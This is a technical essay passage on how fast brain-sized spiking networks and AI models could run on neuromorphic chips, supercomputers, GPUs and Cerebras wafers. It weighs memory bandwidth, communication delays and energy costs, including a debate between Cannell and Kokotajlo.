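Some machines copy neurons more closely than language models do. Each artificial neuron charges up, fires and recovers like a living one. Circuits that imitate neurons directly run up to 10,000 times faster than biological ones, but a whole silicon wafer holds only about 200,000 of them. Supercomputers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but large simulations have usually run slower than the tissue they represent.

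### Capacitors in place of membranes

BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, doesn't calculate what a neuron would do. Each of its neurons is a small analog circuit whose voltage follows the same equation as the voltage of a simple model neuron:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V_rest) + I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. The current I comes from the synapses and pushes the voltage up or down. C is the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it takes to change the voltage by a given amount. Charge also leaks through the membrane, which pulls the voltage back toward its resting value, V_rest. g measures how easily the charge leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Neuroscientists call this the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

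The ratio of membrane capacitance to leak conductance, C/g, determines how quickly a neuron responds. It is around 10 milliseconds in a living neuron and around 10 microseconds on the chip, where a tiny capacitor replaces the membrane and a transistor circuit replaces the leak. According to *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019), the synapses are also about 1,000 times faster than typical biological ones. The whole network can therefore go through the same kind of activity in about a thousandth of the time.

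This speed is partly a side effect of making the analog circuits more precise. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the BrainScaleS engineers used large currents to do this. Large currents fill small capacitors quickly, so the circuits can't respond as slowly as real neurons do. That makes them poorly suited to controlling a robot, because the network would finish reacting before the robot's arm had moved much. The first-generation machine, BrainScaleS-1, was built for a different purpose, which *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) describes as compressing long experiments into manageable times. At 1,000 times biological speed, a day of learning takes 86 seconds and a year takes less than nine hours.

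*Versatile emulation* describes an experiment in which BrainScaleS-2 learns to sort simple images. The brightness of each pixel determines when an input neuron fires. Each possible label has its own output neuron, and the chip chooses the label whose neuron fires first. Training shifts the firing times until the correct neuron fires first. If a biological network needed 30 milliseconds for this decision, the chip would need 30 microseconds.

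A full BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). That is 256 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands for a neuron in the brain. The network in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) ran on a smaller prototype with 32 neurons, each with 32 synapses.

BrainScaleS-1 is larger because its builders left 384 chips joined on one wafer. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) reports up to 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses. The system usually runs 10,000 times faster than biology. *Design Space Exploration of Hardware Spiking Neurons for Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts its peak power at 2 kilowatts, about a hundred times a brain's.

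Analog circuits vary slightly from one to the next, and on an entire wafer some don't work at all. Training can partly correct for this. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) trained a network of several layers while it ran on a wafer, so that the network's weights could adjust to that wafer's flaws.

Every circuit on the wafer works at the same time, so a network of 100,000 neurons takes no longer to run than a network of 100. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) describes this as a major advantage over software. The advantage lasts only as long as the network fits on the hardware, and synapses usually run out before neurons do. A standard model of one square millimetre of cortex has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It would need about 150 BrainScaleS-2 chips for the neurons but more than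 2,000 for the synapses. A brain-sized network would need about 760 million chips.

### Why a fast part isn't a fast network

Some experimental devices are faster still. Researchers at MIT built programmable resistors, which store a weight as a resistance and change it by moving protons in and out of a thin layer of material. Zewe (2022) reports that these devices are about a million times faster than synapses in the brain, so they respond in nanoseconds rather than milliseconds. Superconducting junctions can switch in a few picoseconds, a thousand times faster than the resistors, but their circuits usually need cooling to a few degrees above absolute zero.

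These are the speeds of single, unconnected parts. A mind would need trillions of them, with the right connections and weights. Its speed can't be inferred from the speed of one part alone, just as a language model's speed can't be inferred from the processor's clock speed alone.

Even a large collection of fast parts may not make a useful network. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) describes tangles of tiny wires that form by themselves when a drop of liquid is placed on a surface. Electrical signals pass through the junctions at up to a billion a second, about three million times the rate of the fast human neurons used for comparison. One device had 160 million junctions. But each junction connects directly to only about four others, the networks' memory is mostly short-term, and Rager and Webster knew of no way to train a network using only the changes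 its wires can make.

Distance is a further difficulty. A network that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain has to deliver its spikes 1,000 times sooner. A spike that crosses ten centimetres of brain in a millisecond has to cross the machine in a microsecond, which is long enough for light to travel 200 metres through a fibre. At 10,000 times biological speed, the spike has a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 20 metres. Data-centre networks are too slow for that speed even over short distances. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, put the delay of a modern one at half a microsecond.

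Chips with more neurons have often run only at biological speed. *Verification and Design Methods* lists IBM's TrueNorth, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and Intel's Loihi, with 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. Both are digital and take one second to simulate one second of network activity.

### A square millimetre of cortex

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's 2014 model of a square millimetre of cortex has become the usual test of how fast a machine can simulate neurons. Its leaky integrate-and-fire neurons have a realistic number of synapses, about 3,900 each, so engineers can't make the task easier by simulating fewer connections.

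A conventional computer simulates the network in short steps, usually a tenth of a millisecond of the neurons' time, so a second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. In each step, every processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and records which ones have fired. The processors then collect these spikes into messages and exchange them. Each processor looks up which of its neurons should receive each spike and adds the corresponding connection weights to their inputs.

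When the model was new, one simulated second took several minutes. By 2018, the fastest result in Senk and colleagues' survey was 1.8 seconds, on a single graphics chip. A cluster of ordinary processors took 2.5 seconds, and SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester machine with many thousands of small processor cores, took 20 seconds. A year later, SpiNNaker took one second with the same type of chip because programmers had found a better way to divide the work. In 2023, neuroAIx ran the model 20 times faster than real time, using 35 boards of chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

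Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) raised the record to 22.7 times real time in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. They used four machine-learning chips from the British company Graphcore. These chips keep data in memory next to each processor core, so a core can look up a synapse without waiting for a separate memory chip. Simulating 15 minutes took about 40 seconds and used 11.4 kilojoules, an average of about 290 watts, for the chips alone. Each spike that reached a synapse took at least 17,000 times as much energy as Senk and colleagues estimate for the brain.

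When Schöfmann and colleagues ran the network on eight chips instead of four, it slowed from 22.7 to 15.6 times biological speed. Updating the neurons was already the smallest part of the work, so dividing it among more chips saved little time. More spikes had to travel between chips, which added more time than the extra processors saved.

Researchers would like to run simulations at 100 times real time so that they can study learning over simulated days. At that speed, each round lasts one microsecond, and the delay of a modern data-centre network takes up half of it. On graphics chips, the widely used program GeNN has to start four small programs in every round, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The starts therefore take at least 10 microseconds a round, which limits GeNN to about ten times biological speed, however quickly the chip does the arithmetic.

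### From a monkey's cortex to a human-sized network

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex that deal mainly with vision. The model represents each area by a patch of one square millimetre and has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses in total. On 32 graphics chips, with one area on each, simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds.

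They also tested the same software on a simpler network with random connections. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 graphics chips of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. From this they estimated that JUPITER, a newer European machine in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reported in January 2026 that this demonstrated such a network could run on JUPITER, but the published results don't go that far. To test sizes beyond 1,024 chips, Golosio and colleagues had four processes on Leonardo each build only its share of a larger network. This can show whether a network will fit in memory and how long it takes to set up, but not how fast it would run, because no simulated time passes.

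A simulation of a mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, also from 2025, is much smaller but far more detailed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on 145,728 of Fugaku's computers. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* adds that it has 86 connected regions. According to the Allen Institute, which supplied much of the biological data, the simulation divides each branching neuron into many compartments and tracks the ion flow and voltage in each.

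Feng and colleagues' own simulation has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as a human brain if the low estimate for synapses is right. It runs on 18,432 computers in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. An earlier simulation, the Digital Brain of 2024, had as many neurons but only 47.8 trillion synapses, and according to Golosio and colleagues it didn't store them individually. The main part of the LineShine run took about 2,900 seconds of computing. Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain activity that covered, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the network ran slower than a brain, or by how much.

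The LineShine network matches a brain in size but hasn't learned anything. Brain scans determined how densely its regions connect, but a random number generator chose the individual synapses and their weights, which stay fixed throughout the run. To save memory, the program can discard a neuron's synapses and generate the same ones again whenever the neuron fires. It could hardly do this if experience had changed each weight. Thomas Nowotny, who works on such simulations at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that people can make a simulation as big as a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

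### Where the time goes

LineShine's 18,432 computers could in principle do about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. During the brain simulation they did 2.4 × 10¹⁶, about 1% of that. Most of the machine's arithmetic capacity doesn't help with this task, because the processors spend their time looking up scattered synapses and exchanging spikes.

Feng and colleagues found that the messages carrying spikes between processes (the separately running copies of the program) averaged 357 bytes, while the links between computers work efficiently only with several thousand bytes at a time. Each process also had to send messages to an average of about 19,000 others. The usual solution is to send every message to every process and let each one discard what it doesn't need, which wastes time and bandwidth.

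CerebroSim bundles messages that are going in the same direction and passes them along in several hops. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, about 76 steps on average in this network, so the program doesn't have to deliver every spike right away. It sends the spikes that are due immediately and sends the others while the processors are doing other work. This made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard methods.

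Waiting for the slowest processor also takes time. No processor can start the next round until it has received any spikes from the others, so the busiest one determines how long the round lasts. In the Graphcore simulation, each thread (one of the streams of instructions that a core runs) handled an average of fewer than three active synapses per round. Schöfmann and colleagues calculated that the busiest thread handled roughly 5 to 14 times the average, depending on how they divided up the synapses.

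Biological detail slows some simulations much more than others. Fugaku's mouse cortex had about 62 neurons per computer, while LineShine's network has 4.7 million per computer. LineShine's computers are newer and more powerful, and the two simulations may have run at different speeds, but much of the difference must come from the compartments and ion flows. In networks of simple neurons, the exchange of spikes matters more. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) found that brain-scale simulations ran about ten times slower than real time, and that their speed in each round depended on the interaction between neurons, not on how detailed the neurons were.

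A mind might not need most of this detail. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power allows only a few operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. Senk and colleagues describe a test on the model of a square millimetre of cortex, in which researchers replaced all the different weights within each group of neurons with their average, and the network's measured activity stayed the same. This is very weak evidence about what thinking requires, because the model's weights were random to begin with, whereas in a brain the differences between individual weights probably hold much of what a person has learned.

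### Waiting only for the neighbours

Engineers at Yale, led by Rajit Manohar, have proposed a way to shorten the time brain-like chips spend waiting between steps. TrueNorth, Loihi and most other large chips of this kind use a global barrier, a checkpoint that every neuron must reach before any can start the next step. ScienceBlog's *This Brain Chip Breaks Physics’ Speed Limit on AI* explains that the barrier's signal must cross the entire chip, so on a flat chip the delay grows with the square root of the number of neurons, doubling when that number quadruples. If this held from a million neurons up to 86 billion, the delay would become almost 300 times longer.

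In the Yale design, NeuroScale, a group of neurons waits only for the groups that send it spikes. Suppose neurons A and B are connected to each other and C is connected to neither. A and B have to stay synchronized, but C can be several time steps ahead or behind without changing the result.

The team simulated NeuroScale and the older designs with up to 16,384 cores. NeuroScale's running time barely changed as the network grew, while the systems with a global barrier became steadily slower. At the largest size, NeuroScale was more than four times faster. It kept its advantage when only a small part of the network was active, because the older designs still had to wait for the inactive parts. The full chip doesn't exist yet, but the team ran one network on prototype hardware, in a simulation of that hardware and in ordinary software, and the spikes matched exactly.

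Having each process wait only for the processes that send it data would help a brain-sized network more if its connections were mostly local. If each process needs data from thousands of others, as in the LineShine simulation, it would still have to wait for all of them. The long delays of real axons would help, because a group of neurons could run many steps ahead before it needed a spike from a distant region.

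### Size and speed side by side

The table gives the speed and power of several of these machines, as reported in the works named above or calculated from the figures. A dash means that a value is not reported and can't be calculated.

| Network and machine | Neurons | Synapses | Speed relative to biology | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,072 | 1,000 times faster | – |
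| BrainScaleS-1, one wafer | up to 200,000 | up to 44 million | up to 10,000 times faster | up to 2 kW |
| TrueNorth, one chip | 1 million | 256 million | the same | – |
| Square millimetre of cortex, four Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 300 million | 22.7 times faster | about 290 W, chips only |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 graphics chips | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 times slower | – |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | – | – |
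| Human-sized network, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | – |

The small networks in the table are mostly fast and the macaque model is slow, but this doesn't show that a large network has to be slow. The Heidelberg group wanted to run long experiments quickly and accepted having few synapses to do so. Feng and colleagues wanted a whole brain for studying diseases such as epilepsy, and they cared less about speed than about fitting the model into memory. A fair test would vary only the size of the network.

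The results for the square millimetre of cortex come close to showing the effect of the machine alone, because the network stayed the same while the machines changed. The network's best speed rose about 42-fold between 2018 and 2026, so size alone doesn't determine how fast a network runs.

Two runs of NEST GPU, the software that Golosio and colleagues used, give the best comparison for the effect of size. NEST GPU simulated the square millimetre of cortex at about biological speed on one graphics chip. The macaque model ran on 32 chips of similar age, each handling about 2.5 times as many synapses as the single chip did. A simulated second took 15 seconds, but would have taken less than three if the time had grown only with the work per chip. The comparison is rough because the chips and the activity of the two models differ, but it suggests that connecting the 32 patches to one another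 slowed the simulation about fivefold.

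## A brain-sized network on graphics processors

Supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but most AI runs on graphics chips, which multiply matrices and don't track individual spikes. By common estimates, one such chip does about as much arithmetic per second as a brain, but its memory is far too small to hold a brain-sized network. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that a large group of these chips can therefore run many copies of a brain-sized mind at human speed, but can't run one copy many times faster.

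### A thousand chips and a thousand copies

Cannell estimates that the brain has 200 trillion synapses, each storing about 5 bits. That makes 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). He estimates that a 2021 graphics chip had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store this. The H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes, about 1/1,600 of the total.

The network therefore needs roughly a thousand chips to run at all. Those chips can do a thousand times as much arithmetic as one copy uses. They can run about a thousand copies at once because all the copies can use the same stored connections.

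Because the copies share the same connections, they all have the same knowledge and skills, although each can think about something different. If each copy learned separately, their connections would become different, and every copy would soon need a thousand chips of its own. The copies can avoid this by pooling what they learn. Cannell thinks that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, a thousand copies on about a thousand chips could train a brain-sized model in a month or less for about $1 million.

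At brain speed, a thousand copies together gather 32 years of experience in 12 days, but each copy lives through only 12 days. As with the passages in one of DeepSeek's batches, a copy can't use what another has learned until the shared connections change.

### The cost of fetching every connection

A graphics chip keeps most of its data in separate memory, about 3 centimetres from the arithmetic circuits in Cannell's estimate. Moving one bit along a wire takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. To update every neuron once, which Cannell calls a cycle, the machine has to bring in the strength of every connection:

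10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre × 3 × 10⁷ nanometres = 3,000 joules

At 100 cycles a second, the wires alone would use 300 kilowatts.

Running many copies together spreads this energy use across them. The machine fetches each connection's strength once and multiplies it by a value from each of the thousand copies, just as a language-model service reads its parameters once for many users. Each copy then uses 3 joules per cycle, or 300 watts.

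A brain doesn't need to share the energy of moving connection strengths among many copies, because each synapse stores its own strength and applies it on the spot. Only the neurons' outputs have to move. Since a neuron has thousands of synapses, Cannell estimates that moving only these outputs is about 10,000 times more efficient than moving all the connection strengths. By his figure for wires, a machine built this way would use 0.3 joules a cycle, or 30 watts at 100 cycles a second, to run a single copy.

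### How often a chip can read its memory

Fetching the connections also takes time. If parameters fill a chip's memory, reading all of them once takes the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth. This sets a limit:

full reads per second = bandwidth ÷ capacity

Adding chips to hold a larger network doesn't change the limit, because each chip reads only its own share of the network and all the chips can read at the same time.

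The table applies the rule to four chips. It assumes 100 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 50 terabytes in total. Four bits per parameter is close to Cannell's 5 bits per synapse. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Full reads a second | Chips needed for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 gigabytes | 3.35 terabytes | 42 | 625 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 288 gigabytes | 19.2 terabytes | 67 | 174 |
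| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 gigabytes | 21 petabytes | about 480,000 | about 1,140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (2026) | 44 gigabytes | 43.2 petabytes | about 980,000 | about 1,140 |

The H100's figures come from NVIDIA's specification, and Rubin's come from NVIDIA's page on the rack that contains it. Jon Peddie Research reports a higher bandwidth for Rubin, up to 22 terabytes a second, which would allow 76 reads.

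The Next Platform reports the same memory and bandwidth for the WSE-3 as its manufacturer, Cerebras, does. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* claims that the WSE-3 has 880 times as much on-chip memory as an H100, but this counts only the 0.05 gigabytes on the H100 chip. If we include the separate memory where an H100 stores a network's parameters, the WSE-3 has about half as much as the H100.

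Rubin has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100 but can read all of it only 1.6 times as often. Three racks of 72 Rubin chips could now hold the network that Cannell expected to need about a thousand chips. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubins in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the facility, so the 174 chips needed for the network would use about 435 kilowatts. The same data centre could hold about 230 brain-sized networks, but a network that filled its chips' memory would still run at no more than 67 full reads a second.

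The speed depends on the network. An ordinary language model uses each parameter once per pass, so 42 reads a second allow each user up to 42 tokens a second, five times the human pace of 8.3 that Steinhardt chose. A more brain-like network might use every connection in every step. Cannell puts a step of the brain's processing at about 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps a second, so the H100s, limited to 42, would run such a network at less than half the brain's speed.

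Companies seem to run language models near this limit. *AI Hardware Economics* (2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, describes a service that starts a new batch of users' requests about every 20 milliseconds, roughly the time a chip needs to read its whole memory. Leading models at ordinary speeds take a similar 15 to 19 milliseconds per token, though the companies don't say which chips they use. The notes call shorter intervals between batches physically impossible, but a chip that holds half as many parameters can read them in half the time.

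### Checking the thousand copies

Arithmetic limits how many copies the chips can run. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but this assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications. Otherwise, the rate is about 990 trillion. At two operations per parameter, 625 chips can do about 3,100 passes a second through the whole network.

The owner could divide those passes among 74 copies running at 42 passes a second, or among 370 copies running at 8.3. A single copy would still run at only 42 passes a second, and the arithmetic circuits would sit idle almost 99% of the time. The 625 chips draw up to 438 kilowatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts for each of the 370 copies. Cannell estimates 1 kilowatt or less per copy, so his calculation holds up fairly well for a language model of this size.

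Cannell's estimate of a thousand copies holds up less well for a network that updates every neuron 100 times a second. Such a network would need about 1,500 H100s, each with its memory less than half full, and together they could do enough arithmetic for only 74 copies. He gets a thousand because he matches one chip to one brain by counting only the spikes that reach synapses, and each synapse receives a spike only about once every two seconds.

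The copies also need more memory than his calculation includes. If the chips store one number for each neuron's current state, a thousand copies of 86 billion neurons need 86 trillion numbers. That is nearly as many as the 100 trillion shared parameters, so the owner would have to buy almost twice as many chips.

Language models have the same problem, because the chips must keep a record of each user's text. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 of Cerebras's wafers to handle texts of a million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. They estimate that the larger system would cost more than $20 million upfront.

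### A chain of wafers

By the same rule, a brain-sized network could run more than 10,000 times faster on Cerebras wafers than on H100s, but in practice it would lose nearly all of that advantage.

Part of the loss comes from limited arithmetic speed. A wafer holds 88 billion 4-bit parameters, so a pass through its share of the network takes 176 billion operations. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* puts the previous wafer, the WSE-2, at 7,500 trillion operations a second, and The Next Platform reports that the WSE-3 is twice as fast. A WSE-3 can therefore do the arithmetic for about 85,000 passes a second, although it could read its parameters 480,000 times in that second.

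Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations a second for the WSE-3, about eight times as many as this calculation assumes. The advertised figure probably includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* says the company's figure for the newer CS-4 includes them.

The larger loss comes from how the wafers work together. Reading all the parameters at once would require splitting each layer over all 1,140 wafers, which would then have to exchange results after every layer. The CS-3, the system built around one WSE-3, connects to other machines at 1.2 trillion bits a second (Cerebras 2026), about 140,000 times less than the bandwidth of the wafer's memory. Xie and colleagues conclude that delays and limited bandwidth between wafers rule out such a split even on the newer CS-4. Each wafer instead holds whole layers,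 and a token passes from one wafer to the next.

In a chain, only one wafer at a time works on a given token. Each takes about 12 microseconds for the arithmetic and another 5 to pass the result on:

1,140 × 17 microseconds ≈ 19 milliseconds

One copy would therefore get about 50 passes a second, hardly more than on the 625 H100s. While one wafer worked on that copy, the others could work on other copies, and it would take more than a thousand copies to keep the whole chain busy. The CS-3 draws 23 kilowatts per wafer, so the chain would need about 26 megawatts.

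Real systems are slower than this kind of calculation predicts. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs at least 19 wafers at 16 bits per parameter. The calculation gives a speed of about 6,600 tokens a second for that model, but Cerebras reported 969. A brain-sized chain could likewise fall short of 50 passes a second.

The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, would run the network somewhat faster, at about 110 passes a second by the same calculation. It doubles the speed of each wafer and cuts the delay between wafers to as little as 2 microseconds. Xie and colleagues put the power of a three-wafer rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, so 380 racks would need about 50 megawatts.

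They also point out that the newer wafer has about 2,000 times Rubin's bandwidth, but Cerebras claims only that it serves each user up to 30 times faster than graphics chips. Cerebras got more than 4,400 tokens a second from a model with 120 billion parameters, which fits on two wafers at 4 bits per parameter.

Nobody has run a network of 100 trillion parameters on this hardware, but it may be possible to connect enough of it to do so. DCD reports that a cluster can contain up to 2,048 CS-3s. Cerebras says the CS-4 supports models with more than 50 trillion parameters.

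### Networks that use a fraction of their connections

The calculations so far assume that the network uses every parameter for every token. But many large models are sparse, meaning they divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about one in 18 of its parameters for each token.

Pope's lecture gives a simple way to see what sparsity changes. *Reiner Pope*, a set of study cards for the lecture, states that a pass takes as long as the slower of two jobs, the arithmetic and the reading:

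time of a pass = the larger of (arithmetic time, reading time)

The arithmetic time depends on the number of copies and the number of parameters each token uses. With one copy, the machine has to read only those parameters. If a brain-sized model used one in 18 of its parameters for each token and spread them evenly over 625 H100s, reading them would take 1.3 milliseconds instead of 24. One copy could then run at several hundred passes a second.

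With many copies, the reading time goes back up, because different tokens use different experts. Suppose each token has a one-in-18 chance of using any particular expert. With 18 tokens in a batch, the machine has to read about 64% of the experts. With 100 tokens, it has to read 99.7%, so it can run only about as many passes a second as it could if the model weren't sparse.

But each token still needs only an eighteenth of the arithmetic, so the chips can serve many more copies in each pass. *AI Hardware Economics* estimates that the batch must be at least 300 sequences (separate texts) times the ratio of total to active parameters to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. It uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek-V3, which gives a batch of 2,400 sequences. DeepSeek's own parameter counts give a ratio of 18 and a batch of 5,400.

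A company that wants cheap tokens will therefore use sparsity to run more copies, but one that can afford to leave its chips mostly idle can use it to run a single copy faster.

Brains use a much smaller fraction of their connections at any moment. If the average neuron fires once a second, the average synapse receives one spike a second. A program that fetched only the synapses receiving spikes would read each synapse, on average, once per second of brain activity instead of 100 times. This would cut Cannell's 300 kilowatts to 3, and by the memory rule alone, H100s could then run the network 42 times faster than a brain.

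This is a serious gap in Cannell's argument, but graphics chips are bad at taking advantage of it. The program has to store where each connection leads, and identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, nine times as many as storing the connection's strength. That would multiply the number of chips by about ten, unless the program used shorter addresses for nearby neurons. The copies also can't easily share what they read from memory, because different neurons fire in each. The chips have to exchange spikes too, which seems to have slowed the macaque simulation by Golosio and colleagues about fivefold.

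### More power and more chips

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, raised a different objection in the discussion that followed *Brain Efficiency*. He argued that the brain may be as fast as anything can be on 10 watts, but computers can have much larger energy budgets and so can run much faster. He believed that energy was less than 10% of the cost of computing, and that nobody would mind a machine using ten thousand times as much energy if it were smarter than the best human thinkers and a thousand times faster.

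Cannell answered that a larger budget buys a faster clock without speeding up thought, because the machine uses its speed to simulate a large circuit. An owner who has filled a thousand chips with one network can't make it run a thousand times faster by buying a million chips. The million chips would run a thousand different networks, with a thousand copies of each, all at brain speed.

Cannell and Kokotajlo disagreed less about the price of energy than they seemed to. Cannell estimated that each copy would cost about $2,000 a year in power and cooling, and between $5,000 and $20,000 a year in chip rental. Kokotajlo replied that this didn't sound like a tight limit. Cannell thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was knowledge rather than energy, and he expected early systems to run on graphics chips despite their inefficiency. Kokotajlo disagreed about knowledge, because he thought developers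 were more likely to succeed by running larger models on huge supercomputers than by finding major new insights. They continued to disagree about how much energy would matter later.

Kokotajlo is right that an owner can afford the electricity, but the effect of extra chips on speed depends on how the owner uses them. In Cannell's example of a million chips, each group of a thousand runs separately. The owner could instead spread one copy over all of them, splitting each layer's matrix into smaller blocks as Steinhardt proposed. Each chip would then hold fewer parameters and finish reading them sooner, so ten times as many chips would cut the reading time to a tenth.

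Sharing the reading among more chips doesn't shorten the delays between steps. Suppose the network has 100 layers with two matrix multiplications each, and every multiplication involves at least 9 microseconds of fixed delay, the figure that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used for training. The delays then add at least 1.8 milliseconds to every pass.

| H100 chips | Reading time per pass | Fixed delays | Passes a second |
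|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 24 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds | 39 |
| 6,250 | 2.4 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds | 240 |
| 62,500 | 0.24 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds | 490 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015 milliseconds | 1.8 milliseconds | 550 |

A million chips run one copy about 14 times faster than 625 do. The real speed-up is probably smaller, because messages among so many chips would take longer than assumed in the table. Cannell is therefore right that a million chips wouldn't give a thousandfold speed-up, but he overstates the limit when he says the network couldn't run any faster. The first tenfold increase in chips makes the network six times faster, which a company might well pay for.

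The table doesn't apply to a network that updates all its neurons together. Such a network has a different limit because each cycle needs one round of multiplication instead of 200. Fixed delays would matter less, and exchanging the neurons' outputs between chips would matter more.

Another commenter questioned whether a fast machine needs so many connections. A program that has two clock cycles to find the sine of a number must look it up in an enormous table. With ten cycles it can use a smaller table, and with 200 it can calculate the answer with almost no memory. A brain has time for only about a hundred steps per second, so it may use many synapses to save steps. A machine with fast circuits could take more steps and store less.

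Cannell replied that moving data uses a lot of resources, which usually favours designs that store more and compute in parallel close to the memory. He may be right about energy use, but that doesn't rule out a smaller network that thinks in more steps. An H100 can read a network of 1 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, 6,700 times a second. Cannell said that graphics chips are excellent at running insect-sized brains at high speed, but he doesn't think a network much smaller than a human brain could match one.

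## The power and heat of a brain run a thousand times faster

A brain-sized network on graphics chips would draw hundreds of kilowatts, largely because the chips have to fetch every connection from memory. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell also considers a machine that avoids this by storing each connection's strength where it is used, as the brain does. He estimates that it would draw 10 watts at the brain's top rate of 1 kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz.

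| Rate | Speed relative to a brain | Power | Time for a year of thought | Energy for a year of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz | the same | 10 watts | 1 year | 88 kilowatt-hours |
| 1 megahertz | 1,000 times | 10 kilowatts | 8.8 hours | 88 kilowatt-hours |
| 1 gigahertz | 1 million times | 10 megawatts | 32 seconds | 88 kilowatt-hours |

Power rises with speed, but the energy for each thought stays the same because the machine does the same work in less time. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a year of thought costs about $9 in electricity at any of these speeds. Fourteen H100 chips draw roughly ten kilowatts.

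Nobody has built anything close to Cannell's machine, which would need 100 kilowatts to run 10,000 times faster than biology. At the BrainScaleS-1 wafer's peak power per synapse, running 100 trillion synapses at that speed would take about 4.5 gigawatts.

### When a faster thought takes more energy

The table assumes that each operation takes the same energy at every speed. In ordinary chips it doesn't, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge the wire and the other transistors connected to it. A higher voltage pushes more current through the transistor, so the charging finishes sooner, but it also takes more energy. Two textbook approximations describe this:

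energy per switch ∝ C × V²

top clock rate ∝ (V − V_t)² ÷ V

V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance the transistor has to charge, and V_t is the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. Cannell gives typical values of 1 volt for V and perhaps 0.5 volts for V_t. The table starts from those values and shows what happens when an engineer changes the clock rate of one chip.

| Clock rate | Voltage needed | Energy per operation | Power |
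|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| half | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| normal | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| double | 1.31 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| ten times | 3.4 | 12 | 117 |

Doubling the clock rate multiplies the power by 3.4, so each thought takes 1.7 times the energy. The last row is hypothetical, since 3.4 volts would destroy a modern transistor. Slowing the chip down saves less and less energy, because the voltage has to stay above the transistors' threshold. Transistors also leak current when they aren't switching, and a slow chip leaks for longer during each thought.

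Running a thousand times faster than the brain might not require a higher voltage. Neurons work at about 0.07 volts, with a threshold of around 0.055 volts, and Cannell calculates that a digital computer at those voltages could still run at megahertz rates. But it would make many errors. He estimates that a single electron at 0.07 volts ends up in the wrong state at least 6% of the time, so each signal would need many electrons.

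Cannell's 10-megawatt figure for gigahertz speed, however, is probably too low by his own assumptions. If reaching a gigahertz takes 1 volt instead of 0.07, the energy per operation rises about 200-fold, and the 10 megawatts become 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

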